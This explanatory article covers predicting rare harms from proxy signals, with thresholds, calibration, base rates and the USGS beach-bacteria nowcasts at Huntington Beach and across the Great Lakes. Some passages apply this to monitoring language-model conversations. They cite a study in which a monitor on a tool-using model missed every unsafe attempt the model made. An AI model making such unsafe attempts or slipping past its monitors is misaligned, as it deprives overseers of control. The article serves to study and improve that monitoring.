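# Predicting Rare Harmful Outputs from Fast Proxy Signals

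## Slow tests, fast signals and alert thresholds

Predicting harmful outputs from proxy signals means using quick, cheap measurements to estimate the probability that a slower, more trusted test would find harm. This is useful when a decision is due before the trusted result. For example, a beach manager has to decide in the morning whether to post a warning, but a laboratory culture of *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that indicates faecal contamination, can take 24 hours. Because of this delay, the manager may post a warning when the water is already clean, or fail to post one on the day it is contaminated, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *Real-Time Assessments of Water Quality* (2019). The agency and its partners therefore run "nowcasts", statistical models that use turbidity, wave height, recent rainfall and similar readings to estimate the bacteria count or the probability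 that it exceeds the water-quality standard.

Companies that operate language models, the systems behind chatbots, have the same timing problem. The model's reply goes out within seconds, but judging a reply carefully may require a human reviewer, and judging a prompt carefully may require sampling the model's answer thousands of times.

The same terms apply in both fields. The *slow test* is the trusted measurement that arrives late or is expensive, such as the culture, the human review or the repeated sampling. Its *limit* is the value above which a result counts as harmful, and an *exceedance* is a case whose result is above the limit. A *proxy signal* is a quick measurement that is statistically related to the slow test. The *exceedance probability* is a model's estimate, based on one or more proxy signals, of the probability that the slow test would exceed the limit. The operator raises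 an alert when this probability, or a cruder score, passes the *alert threshold*. The operator must also choose the *alarm unit*, which is what counts as one case. It may be a beach day, a message, a conversation or an AI agent's whole task. This choice affects false alarms, because a long conversation gives many more chances for one than a single message does.

### The four outcomes of an alert

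When the slow result arrives, each case falls into one of four cells. For example, USGS compared its nowcast for Huntington Beach, on Lake Erie in Ohio, with 1,186 culture results from 2006 to 2018. The agency published only percentages, but approximate counts can be calculated from them.

| | Slow test above the limit | Slow test within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | True alert: about 138 | False alarm: about 104 |
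| No alert | Miss: about 82 | Correct silence: about 862 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases that are exceedances, here about 18.5 percent. The *detection rate*, also called sensitivity, recall or true positive rate, is the share of exceedances that raise an alert, here 62.7 percent. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that raise an alert, here 10.8 percent, and specificity is one minus this rate. *Precision* is the share of alerts that are exceedances, here 138 out of 242, or about 57 percent.

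Before nowcasts, managers relied on the previous day's culture. At Huntington Beach, that method caught 28.4 percent of exceedances and had a false-alarm rate of 15.0 percent. The nowcast more than doubled detection with fewer false alarms, but still missed over a third of exceedances. *Accuracy*, the share of all cases classified correctly, does not show how many exceedances a method catches or how many false alarms it raises. The nowcast's accuracy was 84.3 percent and the previous day's culture's was 74.5 percent, but a manager who never posted a warning would have been right on about 81.5 percent of days.

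### Two senses of "calibrated"

Forecasters and engineers use "calibrated" for two different properties. In the forecaster's sense, a *calibrated probability* matches observed frequency. In the medical example given in *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019), 10 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 10 percent have or develop the condition. A model can rank patients well without being calibrated. The paper cites a validation of two heart-risk models on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well (0.771 and 0.776 on AUROC, explained below), but one overstated the risks. At the customary 20 percent threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for the well-calibrated model.

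In the engineer's sense, calibration means setting the alert threshold. The developer takes a *calibration set*, labelled past cases that were not used in training, and picks a threshold that would have given an acceptable false-alarm rate on them. The scores need not be probabilities. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) allow "uncalibrated numeric values", provided that a higher score means a higher probability of harm. They also show that the obvious way of choosing the threshold is unreliable. In each of 1,000 simulated data sets, they took the lowest threshold whose false-alarm rate on the sample was at most 5 percent. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true rate below 5 percent. The sample rate varies around the true rate, so a threshold that just meets the limit on past data will exceed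 it about half the time. A certified threshold, one with a stated confidence of staying within the limit, has to be stricter.

Calibrated probabilities and a good alert threshold can each exist without the other. Squaring every probability from a perfectly calibrated model makes the probabilities wrong, turning 20 percent into 4 percent. But the cases stay in the same order, so a threshold picked from past data will still raise exactly the same alerts. A forecaster who announces an 18.5 percent risk at Huntington Beach every morning is calibrated over the years, but any threshold on that forecast produces a warning either every day or never. More realistically, an operator may have excellent probabilities but apply a 50 percent threshold out of habit, without knowing the resulting false-alarm rate.

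The two properties also fail under different changes. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to correct a probability when the base rate changes but harmful and harmless cases each look as they did before. The correct new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on a set that is half harmful, and it gives a conversation a 90 percent probability of harm, which is odds of 9 to 1. In live use, where 10 conversations in a million are harmful, the same evidence supports a probability of about 0.009 percent. This shift does not change the detection rate or false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. Those rates change when the cases themselves change, for instance when users bring a new kind of harmless request that resembles the harmful ones.

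### The cost rule

How high should the threshold be? Let a false alarm cost c_FP and a miss cost c_FN, and let correct decisions cost nothing. For a case with exceedance probability p, an alert is mistaken with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Silence is mistaken with probability p, at an expected cost of p × c_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN,

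and solving for p gives

p > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the threshold is 50 percent, and if a miss is 99 times as bad, it is 1 percent. The 29 percent threshold chosen at Huntington Beach corresponds to a miss being about two and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

Elkan gives this derivation, as do Ling and Sheng (2008) in the later *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*. It assumes that the probability is calibrated in the forecaster's sense. If the scores only rank cases correctly, Ling and Sheng note, the operator can instead search past data for the threshold with the lowest total cost. The derivation also assumes that correct decisions cost nothing. Closing a beach on a truly bad day still loses visitors, but the operator can meet this assumption by replacing each cost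 with the difference between the costs of the wrong and right decisions for the same state of the water. The original costs must then share a baseline. Elkan found that a widely used credit data set breaks this condition, because its cost table lists a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, though the bank's cash position after a refusal is the same either way.

The simple formula also assigns the same loss to every miss. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the loss grows with the size of the transaction, so the threshold should fall as the amount rises. The formula also treats each case separately. If reviewers can read only 100 conversations a day, they will read the 100 with the highest scores, whatever threshold the formula gives.

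Often nobody can quantify the harm of a miss. Operators then usually set the highest false-alarm rate they can tolerate and look for the best detection rate within that limit. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach that Tong and colleagues implement. It needs a threshold calibrated on past data, but no probabilities or explicit weights for the two kinds of error. The limit still implies a weight for misses relative to false alarms, and that weight is different at 0.1 percent than at 5 percent.

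### What rarity does to an alert

At a beach with a base rate near one in five, most alerts can be right. Write b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Then

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

If 10 of 1,000,000 conversations are harmful, a monitor with a 90 percent detection rate and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, a hundredth of the nowcast's, raises 9 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones from the 999,990 harmless conversations. Its precision is 9 in 1,009, or about 0.9 percent. For half of the alerts to be real at the same detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 1 in 111,000.

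When harm is rare, precision depends far more on the false-alarm rate than on the detection rate. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from break-ins. Even with perfect detection, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. Cutting that rate to 1 in 100,000 would raise the share to two thirds. If detection then fell from 100 to 70 percent, the share would still be 58 percent. Axelsson also expected that a security officer who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms.

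A monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the example with a million conversations, someone who reads the 1,009 alerts will find 9 of the 10 harmful conversations. Under the cost rule, reading them is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 111 times as bad as a needless review. If each alert instead cuts off the user, the same monitor may do more damage than it prevents.

Accuracy doesn't show any of this. The monitor errs about 1,001 times in a million, so it is 99.9 percent accurate, while a monitor that never raises an alert is 99.999 percent accurate. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a more respected measure that also fails, but less obviously. The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) gives the standard interpretation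 of the area as the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. Because the definition draws one case of each kind, AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate or on any particular threshold.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that AUROC equals one minus the average false-alarm rate, where the average is taken over thresholds set at the scores of the harmful cases. An AUROC of 0.999 therefore means that, on average, 0.1 percent of harmless cases outscore a harmful one, which is 1,000 cases in a million conversations. Two monitors with this same AUROC can perform very differently. Suppose 10 of the conversations are harmful and there is room for only 100 alerts. A monitor that ranks 1,000 harmless conversations above each of the harmful ones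 catches none of them. Another that ranks 9 harmful conversations at the very top and the last one below 10,000 harmless ones catches 9.

This can also happen with real monitors. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested a monitor with an AUROC of 0.922 on a tool-using language model. With the threshold set in advance to allow a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the monitor detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

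A common remedy is to plot precision against recall. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) argues for this because readers misjudge specificity when harm is rare, and a specificity of 99.9 percent does sound like very few false alarms. McDermott and colleagues dispute the wider claim that the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than the area under the ROC curve whenever one class is rare. The precision-recall area gives most weight to ranking mistakes among the highest scores. That suits an operator who mainly wants to avoid false alarms, but it is a poor choice when misses are the main worry, because the harmful cases the operator most needs to catch are then those with low scores. An operator who has already chosen a threshold can report the detection rate and false-alarm rate at that threshold, along with the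 base rate, instead of either area.

### When the slow test finds nothing

Rarity affects the slow test as well. Suppose reviewers check n random cases and find no harm. If the true rate of harm is p, a clean sample like this has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95 percent limit on the rate is the value of p at which that probability has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small p the left side is close to −n × p. The upper limit on p is therefore roughly 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without complications. If reviewers find no harm in 3,000 random cases, the harm rate could still be as high as about 0.1 percent at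 95 percent confidence, or 1,000 harmful conversations in a million. To lower the limit to 10 in a million, they would need about 300,000 cases without harm. Gao uses the same algebra to show that certifying a 5 percent false-alarm threshold takes at least 59 independent harmless cases.

The bound holds if the cases are independent and drawn at random from the population that matters, and if the slow test never misses harm. If reviewers recognise only half of the harmful cases, the limit doubles. The bound is also an upper limit, not an estimate of the rate, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such bounds out of caution can backfire when they are fed into later decisions, for example as p in the cost rule. The paper's alternative is a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior belief about the rate and updates it with the data. When the data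 contain no events, however, the result is sensitive to the choice of prior. After 3,000 clean cases, a prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives a mean rate of about 0.033 percent, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard "uninformative" choice, gives about half that.

### Three different questions

People use proxy signals to answer different questions that are easy to confuse. A beach manager wants to know whether this morning's water is over the limit. A company that reports on its service wants to know how often harm occurs across all conversations. A developer may want to know, before a release, how bad the worst case will be when use grows from a small trial to millions of people.

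A tool for judging single cases can be useless for measuring how often harm occurs. In the example with a million conversations, alerts are about 100 times as common as harm. Subtracting the expected false alarms can correct for this, but only if the operator knows the false-alarm rate very precisely. If the operator believes the rate is 0.09 percent when it is really 0.10 percent, the corrected estimate is about 120 harmful conversations when there are actually 10.

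The frequency of harm also doesn't determine how bad the worst case will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) points out that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. It defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* as the probability that a sampled answer to that prompt shows the harmful behaviour. It then distinguishes the largest elicitation probability among all prompts from the probability that at least one harmful answer appears. Imagine two systems that each receive a million prompts. In the first, every prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000. In the second, 10 prompts produce harm every time and the rest never do. The expected number of harmful answers is 10 in both systems, and at least one is almost certain. But in the second system, anyone who finds one of those 10 prompts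 can repeat the harm at will. A test that samples one answer to each of 1,000 random prompts would find no harm about 99 times in 100, whichever system it tested.

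## Huntington Beach, Ohio: choosing a 29 percent threshold

The beach manager uses the Huntington Beach nowcast to judge whether this morning's water is over the limit. *Procedures for Developing Models To Predict Exceedances of Recreational Water-Quality Standards* (Francy and Darner, 2006) describes how the USGS built the nowcast, in enough detail for managers of other beaches to copy the method. It includes the regression output, the error counts used to choose the alert threshold, and the source code that calculates each morning's probability, so a reader can redo the calculations.

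The slow test is a culture, in which a laboratory filters a water sample, incubates the filter on a growth medium and counts the *E. coli* colonies. This takes at least 18 to 24 hours. Ohio's limit for a single sample is 235 colony-forming units (CFU) per 100 mL. The state began using this limit for beach notices only in December 2005, so Francy and Darner applied it to the earlier summers as a benchmark. They compared their model with the previous day's culture, which *Models for Predicting Recreational Water Quality at Lake Erie Beaches* (Francy, Darner and Bertke, 2006) describes as Ohio's official practice.

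### The data and the equation

Staff from the Cuyahoga County Board of Health collected water at two points in the swimming area on Monday to Thursday mornings from May to September, and averaged the two counts. They sampled on 261 days between 2000 and 2004, and the regression uses 248 of them. The count was above the limit on 44 of those 248 days, a base rate of 17.7 percent. Because counts ranged widely, from 2 to 6,600, the model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the count.

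The staff also recorded quick measurements that might correlate with contamination: turbidity (the cloudiness of the water), the number of birds on the beach, and wave height, judged by eye. Rainfall and wind data came from Cleveland's Hopkins airport. Francy and Darner then looked for variables whose relation to the bacteria count held from year to year. The correlation between the logarithm of turbidity and the logarithm of the count was 0.54 over the five summers and statistically significant in each. Rain in the previous 24 hours was also significant every year, though its overall correlation was weaker, at 0.34.

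Day of the year failed this test. Its correlation with the bacteria count was −0.38 in 2000 and 0.35 in both 2001 and 2002, so a model fitted to the first summer would have had the direction of the trend wrong in the next two. The number of birds was significant only in 2000, when more birds were associated with fewer bacteria, a relationship the authors thought unreasonable. Wind direction made no clear difference, but bacteria counts rose with wave height.

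The authors compared 20 combinations of the remaining variables. They ranked them with Mallows' Cp, a statistic that compares the error of a small model with the error of a model containing every candidate variable. Turbidity alone, in logarithms, had an adjusted R² of 0.29, meaning that it explained 29 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the count after a correction for the number of variables. Wave height and rain raised this to 0.38, and no combination on the list did better. The chosen equation was

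log₁₀(*E. coli*) = 0.144 × wave height + 0.301 × weighted rain + 0.563 × log₁₀(turbidity) + 0.914.

Wave height in this equation is a category from 1 to 4, not a height in feet. Category 1 is 0 to 2 feet, category 2 is 1 to 3 feet, category 3 is 2 to 4 feet, and category 4 covers larger waves, which the program describes as 3 to 6 feet. Weighted rain is twice the inches of rain in the last 24 hours plus the inches in the 24 hours before that. Turbidity is in nephelometric turbidity ratio units, which measure how strongly the water scatters light.

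Because the equation predicts the logarithm of the count, each term multiplies the predicted count. One step up in wave category raises the predicted count by about 39 percent, one weighted inch of rain doubles it, and a tenfold rise in turbidity multiplies it by about 3.7. An inch of rain overnight counts as two weighted inches, so it quadruples the prediction.

The model's adjusted R² of 0.38 leaves most of the variation unexplained. Its root mean square error, a typical distance between the predicted and measured logarithms, is 0.52, or a factor of about 3.3 in the count. Predicting the average every day would give an error of about 0.66, so the three proxy signals reduce the error by only about a fifth.

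### From a predicted count to a probability

Take a morning with waves in category 2, 0.5 weighted inches of rain and a turbidity of 50. The logarithm of 50 is 1.699, so the equation gives

0.144 × 2 + 0.301 × 0.5 + 0.563 × 1.699 + 0.914 = 2.309,

and 10 to the power 2.309 is about 204 CFU per 100 mL. A manager who compared this number with the limit of 235 would leave the beach open. But the prediction is only 13 percent below the limit, while a typical error is a factor of 3.3, so the water is almost as likely to be over the limit as under it.

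To put a number on this, Francy and Darner assume that the measured logarithms scatter around the prediction in a bell-shaped curve. They first calculate how far the limit lies above the prediction, in units of the standard error of prediction:

x = (log₁₀ 235 − predicted log₁₀ *E. coli*) / standard error of prediction.

The exceedance probability is the probability that a variable with Student's t distribution is greater than x. Student's t is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal curve, to account for the size of the error being an estimate. Its shape depends on the degrees of freedom, the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. With 248 − 4 = 244 degrees of freedom, the curve is practically normal. On the example morning, x is (2.371 − 2.309) / 0.52, or about 0.12, and the probability of a larger value is about 45 percent.

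The 0.52 only approximates the standard error of prediction. It measures how widely individual days scatter around the fitted equation but leaves out the uncertainty in the four coefficients. The paper's program adds this second source of error using the coefficients' covariance matrix, which the paper also prints. For the example morning, the full standard error is 0.525, and the probability is still 45 percent. Even with category 4 waves, four weighted inches of rain and a turbidity of 100, the standard error rises only to about 0.56. Almost all the uncertainty comes from variation that the three signals do not capture, so more summers of the same measurements would hardly reduce it.

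The program also prints a 90 percent prediction interval, about 28 to 1,490 CFU for the example morning. Earlier USGS studies had found similarly wide intervals, and Francy and Darner calculated the exceedance probability hoping it would be more accurate than the predicted count.

However, the probability adds almost no information to the predicted count. The standard error barely changes from day to day, so the two rank the days in nearly the same order. A probability of 50 percent corresponds exactly to a predicted count of 235, and on the 248 days, both thresholds had a detection rate of 36.4 percent and a false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent. The practical benefit of the probability is that the manager can easily choose a threshold other than 50 percent.

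### Moving the threshold

Francy and Darner counted the errors at ten thresholds, using the same 248 days to which they had fitted the equation.

| Alert threshold (percent) | Misses | False alarms | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 | 5 | 215 |
| 45 | 26 | 9 | 213 |
| 40 | 25 | 12 | 211 |
| 35 | 24 | 16 | 208 |
| 31 | 19 | 19 | 210 |
| 30 | 19 | 19 | 210 |
| 29 | 18 | 20 | 210 |
| 28 | 18 | 23 | 207 |
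| 27 | 17 | 24 | 207 |
| 26 | 16 | 27 | 205 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 29 percent raises the number of false alarms from 5 to 20 and cuts the number of misses from 28 to 18. The detection rate rises from 36 to 59 percent and the false-alarm rate from 2.5 to 9.8 percent. On average, there are 1.5 additional false alarms for each miss avoided, but the ratio varies with the threshold. Going from 45 to 35 percent adds seven false alarms and avoids only two misses, whereas going from 35 to 31 percent adds three false alarms and avoids five misses.

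Francy and Darner wanted the lowest threshold with the most correct results, the fewest misses, or both. In this table, the 50 percent threshold has the most correct results, but the 26 percent threshold has the fewest misses. They acknowledge that the choice is "somewhat subjective". They considered misses especially troubling, because a manager then tells people that contaminated water is acceptable, and they regarded 29 percent as a compromise that lets the manager "err on the safe side". The 29 and 30 percent thresholds give different results on two days. The lower threshold catches an exceedance on one and raises a false alarm on the other.

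Francy and Darner did not state how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the probabilities are calibrated, the cost rule gives the ratio that their threshold implies. With r standing for the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm,

0.29 = 1 / (1 + r), so r = 0.71 / 0.29 ≈ 2.4.

The error counts give a second, rougher estimate that does not require calibrated probabilities. If each miss counts as r false alarms, 29 percent gives the lowest weighted error total of the ten thresholds for any r between 1.5 and 3.5. If r is below 1.5, the manager should choose 50 percent. If r is above 3.5, the best of the ten is 26 percent, though a threshold lower than any in the table might be better still.

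To judge whether 2.4 is a sensible ratio, a manager would need to know how many people fall ill after a miss and how much a needless warning harms visitors. *Use of predictive models and rapid methods to nowcast bacteria levels* (Francy, 2009) lists the lack of supporting epidemiological data among the reasons few beaches had adopted such models.

The 29 percent threshold corresponds to a predicted count of about 121 CFU. At a 29 percent chance of exceeding the limit, x is about 0.55, and with a standard error of 0.52 the predicted logarithm is about 2.083. The manager therefore posts a warning when the predicted count reaches about half the limit. The example morning, with a predicted count of 204, would get one. On a dry morning with waves in category 1, turbidity has to reach about 65 to trigger a warning. After an inch of rain overnight, with waves in category 3, a turbidity of about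 2 is enough.

The implied cost ratio of 2.4 depends on the model's probabilities being calibrated, which Francy and Darner did not report checking. Their error counts allow a coarse check. The model gave a probability between 29 and 50 percent on 25 of the 248 days, and 10 of those 25 days (40 percent) were exceedances, about what a calibrated model would produce. Above 50 percent, 16 of 21 days were exceedances, and below 29 percent, 18 of 202 were. Finer bands hold too few days to be informative. For example, 6 of the 10 days between 29 and 35 percent were exceedances, but only 4 of the 15 days between 35 and 50 percent were. The check is lenient because all these days were also used to fit the equation.

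### The test in 2005

The USGS tested the model on data from the summer of 2005, which it had not used to build the model. Over 50 days, the model with its 29 percent threshold caught 4 of 8 exceedances and raised false alarms on 5 of the other 42 days. The detection rate fell from 59 percent on the earlier data to 50 percent, and the false-alarm rate rose from 9.8 percent to 11.9 percent. A small decline in performance is normal when developers first measure it on the same days they used to choose the equation and threshold.

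The previous day's culture caught no exceedances. Francy and Darner write in their summary that it missed all eight, but their graph for this method covers only 41 days and six exceedances. The staff took no samples on Sundays, so the culture method produced fewer predictions than the model did. The comparison is therefore between the model's 4 of 8 and the culture's 0 of 6, over somewhat different sets of days.

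Both samples are very small. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is about 16 to 84 percent for 4 of 8, and 0 to about 46 percent for 0 of 6. The intervals overlap widely, so one summer of data was too little to show how much better the model was. Francy and colleagues noted that the validation covered only one year at one beach, and they planned to repeat it in 2006.

The 2005 results do not support the lower threshold either. A 50 percent threshold, which is equivalent to comparing the predicted count with 235, also caught 4 of the 8 exceedances, with only 2 false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 29 percent added three false alarms and no detections. This may have been bad luck. In the earlier data the lower threshold caught an extra 10 of 44 exceedances, and at that rate there is about a one in eight chance that it would catch no extra ones among eight exceedances. With the 29 percent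 threshold, the model's accuracy that summer was 82 percent, slightly below the 84 percent that would have come from never posting a warning.

### The next three summers

After the test, Francy and Darner added the 2005 data and refitted the equation. With the extra summer, day of the year became a significant predictor overall, and they included it despite its earlier changes of sign. The new equation had an adjusted R² of 0.42 and a threshold of 27 percent, and its forecasts went online for the public on 30 May 2006.

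The laboratory continued to culture the water while the nowcast was running, so the USGS could check the forecast against the slower culture result whether or not the model had raised an alert. It could then count misses as well as false alarms. The USGS used each summer's results to revise the equation and the threshold for the next summer.

Three later publications give the results for 2006 to 2008: *Nowcasting Bacteria Levels and Beach Advisories at Lake Erie Beaches*, by Francy, Darner and colleagues; *Nowcasting Beach Advisories at Ohio Lake Erie Beaches*, by Francy and Darner (2007); and *Testing and Refining the Ohio Nowcast at Two Lake Erie Beaches*, by Francy, Bertke and Darner (2009). The table below combines these results with those of the 2005 test. Its false-alarm columns show false alarms out of the number of harmless days.

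| Summer | Threshold (percent) | Model: exceedances caught | Model: false alarms | Previous day's culture: exceedances caught | Previous day's culture: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 29 | 4 of 8 | 5 of 42 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 35 |
| 2006 | 27 | 15 of 26 | 6 of 59 | 7 of 25 | 18 of 59 |
| 2007 | 31 | 8 of 15 | 11 of 89 | 4 of 13 | 11 of 88 |
| 2008 | 28, then 27 | 8 of 14 | 10 of 92 | 1 of 14 | 13 of 91 |

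Over the four summers, the models detected 35 of 63 exceedances, or 56 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 11 percent. The 95 percent interval for the detection rate now runs from the low 40s to the high 60s. The USGS changed the equation and threshold every year, so these totals describe the whole routine of annual refitting rather than any single equation. These rates are fairly close to the agency's later figures for 2006 to 2018.

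The previous day's culture caught 12 of 58 exceedances, or 21 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 17 percent. This was barely better than chance, since the method produced warnings on 17.5 percent of days, and the same number of warnings posted on random days would have caught 17.5 percent of exceedances on average. Although the culture is the trusted test, one morning's count at Huntington was a poor guide to the next morning's water, and three rough signals from the same morning were more useful.

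In the summer of 2006, exceedances occurred on 26 of 85 days, about twice the usual share. The model's detection and false-alarm rates hardly changed, but its precision, the share of alerts that were correct, rose from 44 percent in 2005 to 71 percent because the base rate was higher.

In 2007, all seven misses came before 29 July, and nine of the eleven false alarms came after 22 July. Francy and Darner found the same seasonal pattern when they applied that year's model to all the data since 2000. The model missed 54 percent of exceedances up to 23 July, with a false-alarm rate of 6 percent, and 31 percent later in the season, with a false-alarm rate of 16 percent. Although the equation included day of the year, its probabilities seem to have been too low in early summer and too high in late summer. An overall error count would not have shown this, because the two faults partly cancel out.

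For 2008 the USGS fitted a separate equation to each part of the season, with thresholds of 28 and 27 percent. The model caught 4 of 8 exceedances in the first part and 4 of 6 in the second, but there were too few exceedances to show whether the split had helped detection. False alarms were now more common in the first part. Francy and colleagues recorded rates equivalent to 8 false alarms on 58 harmless days before 24 July and 2 on 34 afterwards.

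## Bacteria and algal-toxin forecasts at other beaches

Managers of other beaches can follow the Huntington procedure, collecting their own data and fitting their own equation, or they can use an equation fitted to another beach. A large trial on the Great Lakes tested the procedure in 2012. Between 2010 and 2012, the USGS worked with 23 state and local agencies at 49 beaches in seven states, supported by federal restoration money. Francy, Brady and colleagues (2013) report the results in *Developing and Implementing Predictive Models for Estimating Recreational Water Quality*. According to Mednick's *Implementing Predictive Models*, the number of beaches using such tools grew from a handful to more than 50 in the first three years of the federal funding.

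The agencies fitted most models to data from the summers of 2010 and 2011, usually by linear regression in Virtual Beach, a free program from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The most common proxy signals were turbidity, day of the year, the change in lake level over 24 hours, wave height, wind and recent rain. Alert thresholds ranged from 18 to 29 percent at six beaches in Presque Isle State Park, Pennsylvania, but ten of the eleven Wisconsin models used 50 percent. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 18 percent is appropriate when a miss is about 4.6 times as bad as a false alarm.

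### Forty-two models in the summer of 2012

The agencies then tested 42 models on data from the summer of 2012, which they had not used for fitting, and compared the models' performance with that of the previous day's culture. The table sums the counts that Francy and colleagues give for each beach, with one apparent misprint corrected. The counts for the two methods cover slightly different days.

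| State (models) | Model: exceedances caught | Model: false alarms on harmless days | Previous day's culture: exceedances caught | Previous day's culture: false alarms on harmless days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois (8) | 8 of 75 | 24 of 489 | 19 of 65 | 58 of 436 |
| Michigan (2) | 1 of 4 | 14 of 121 | 0 of 0 | 4 of 136 |
| New York (5) | 29 of 50 | 37 of 359 | 16 of 62 | 45 of 417 |
| Ohio (10) | 105 of 188 | 92 of 591 | 66 of 164 | 91 of 489 |
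| Pennsylvania (6) | 23 of 67 | 20 of 478 | 8 of 65 | 56 of 454 |
| Wisconsin (11) | 53 of 94 | 50 of 478 | 32 of 94 | 61 of 474 |
| All (42) | 219 of 478 | 237 of 2,516 | 141 of 450 | 315 of 2,406 |

Overall, the models caught 46 percent of exceedances and had a false-alarm rate of 9.4 percent, compared with 31 and 13.1 percent for the culture. At 24 of the 42 beaches, the model's accuracy was at least 5 percentage points higher than the culture's. Francy and colleagues' goals for a good model were to be correct on at least 80 percent of days, catch at least half of exceedances, and give false alarms on at most 15 percent of harmless days. The models met the accuracy goal at 28 beaches and the false-alarm goal at 34, but the detection goal at only 17, compared with 4 for the culture.

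The models were right on 83.4 percent of days, but never posting a warning would have been right on 84.0 percent. A model is more accurate than never warning only if its true alerts outnumber its false alarms, which happened at just 10 of the 42 beaches. The models do better if a miss counts as 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio implied at Huntington. Their 219 detections are then worth about 526 false alarms, and they raised 237. The traditional culture method's 141 detections are worth about 338 false alarms, and it raised 315, so by this measure it was hardly better than posting no warnings.

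The models did worst in Illinois. Chicago had begun using its five models for public advisories that summer, and they caught 7 of 58 exceedances, while the previous day's culture caught 16 of 47. Francy and colleagues point to the dry weather, since three of the five models relied on rainfall data. Drought does not fully explain the poor results, however. At 63rd Street Beach, the share of days over the limit rose from 15.6 percent in the years used to fit the model to 24 percent in 2012, and the model missed 15 of the 16 exceedances. No river enters the lake at Chicago, and the likely sources of contamination are gull droppings, contaminated sand and currents that trap dirty water near the shore. The city still planned to continue all five nowcasts in 2013.

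The Pennsylvania counts show how quickly a threshold can go out of date. On the days used for fitting, the six models caught 51 of 81 exceedances, or 63 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 9.1 percent. In 2012 they caught 34 percent, with a false-alarm rate of 4.2 percent. Because false alarms also became rarer, the usual loss of detection on new data does not explain the change. The models raised alerts on 15 percent of days in the fitting years and 8 percent in 2012, even though exceedances became slightly more common. Their predicted probabilities had evidently drifted downwards, so lower thresholds would probably have caught some of the missed exceedances.

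### Why neighbouring beaches need different equations

Three Wisconsin beaches on Lake Superior lie less than 6 miles apart, and each had its own model. The Thompson model predicted all 3 exceedances, with one false alarm. The Kreher model predicted 3 of 5, and the Maslowski model 3 of 16. Maslowski is closest to the mouths of two creeks, one of which sometimes flows backwards when the bay's water level swings. It also averaged 39 birds, compared with 6 and 8 at the other two beaches.

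Even turbidity, the most widely useful signal, doesn't indicate the same thing at every beach. At Fischer and Hika, on Lake Michigan, drifting algae clouded the water on days when *E. coli* was not consistently high, and the Fischer model raised false alarms on 13 of 41 harmless days. The Huntington equation also relies on turbidity, so it would be prone to the same mistake at these beaches.

Sharing a model can work where beaches share a source of contamination. At Point Beach in Wisconsin, one model fitted to combined data from three adjacent sites, with turbidity measured locally, caught 4 of the 7 to 9 exceedances at each site. In Indiana, the USGS combined data from five beaches near Burns Ditch, a polluted channel. The regression explained about 70 percent of the variation during north winds, when the ditch affects the beaches most, but only about 30 percent during south winds. Conversely,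 the single beach at Maumee Bay in Ohio received two equations after an unsuccessful test in 2011, one for each direction of flow in a nearby ditch.

These cases give reason to expect that an equation will fail when it is used unchanged at a new beach, but they do not measure how badly. Fitting an equation to local data may also fail. EPA cautions in *Predictive Tools for Beach Notification* (2010) that after a beach has paid for data, software and expertise, there is "no guarantee that a useful predictive tool will be produced".

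### Twenty-five beaches in California

*Sunny with a chance of gastroenteritis* (Thoe, Gold and colleagues, 2015) compared five kinds of model to see whether a different kind would help. Two were regressions that predict bacteria counts (multiple linear and partial least squares). The others were neural networks, logistic regression, which predicts the probability of an exceedance directly, and classification trees, which sort days by a series of yes-or-no questions. The study covered 25 beaches and more than 700 models, according to a summary for a 2016 EPA conference by Leslie Griffin of Heal the Bay, a Los Angeles environmental group.

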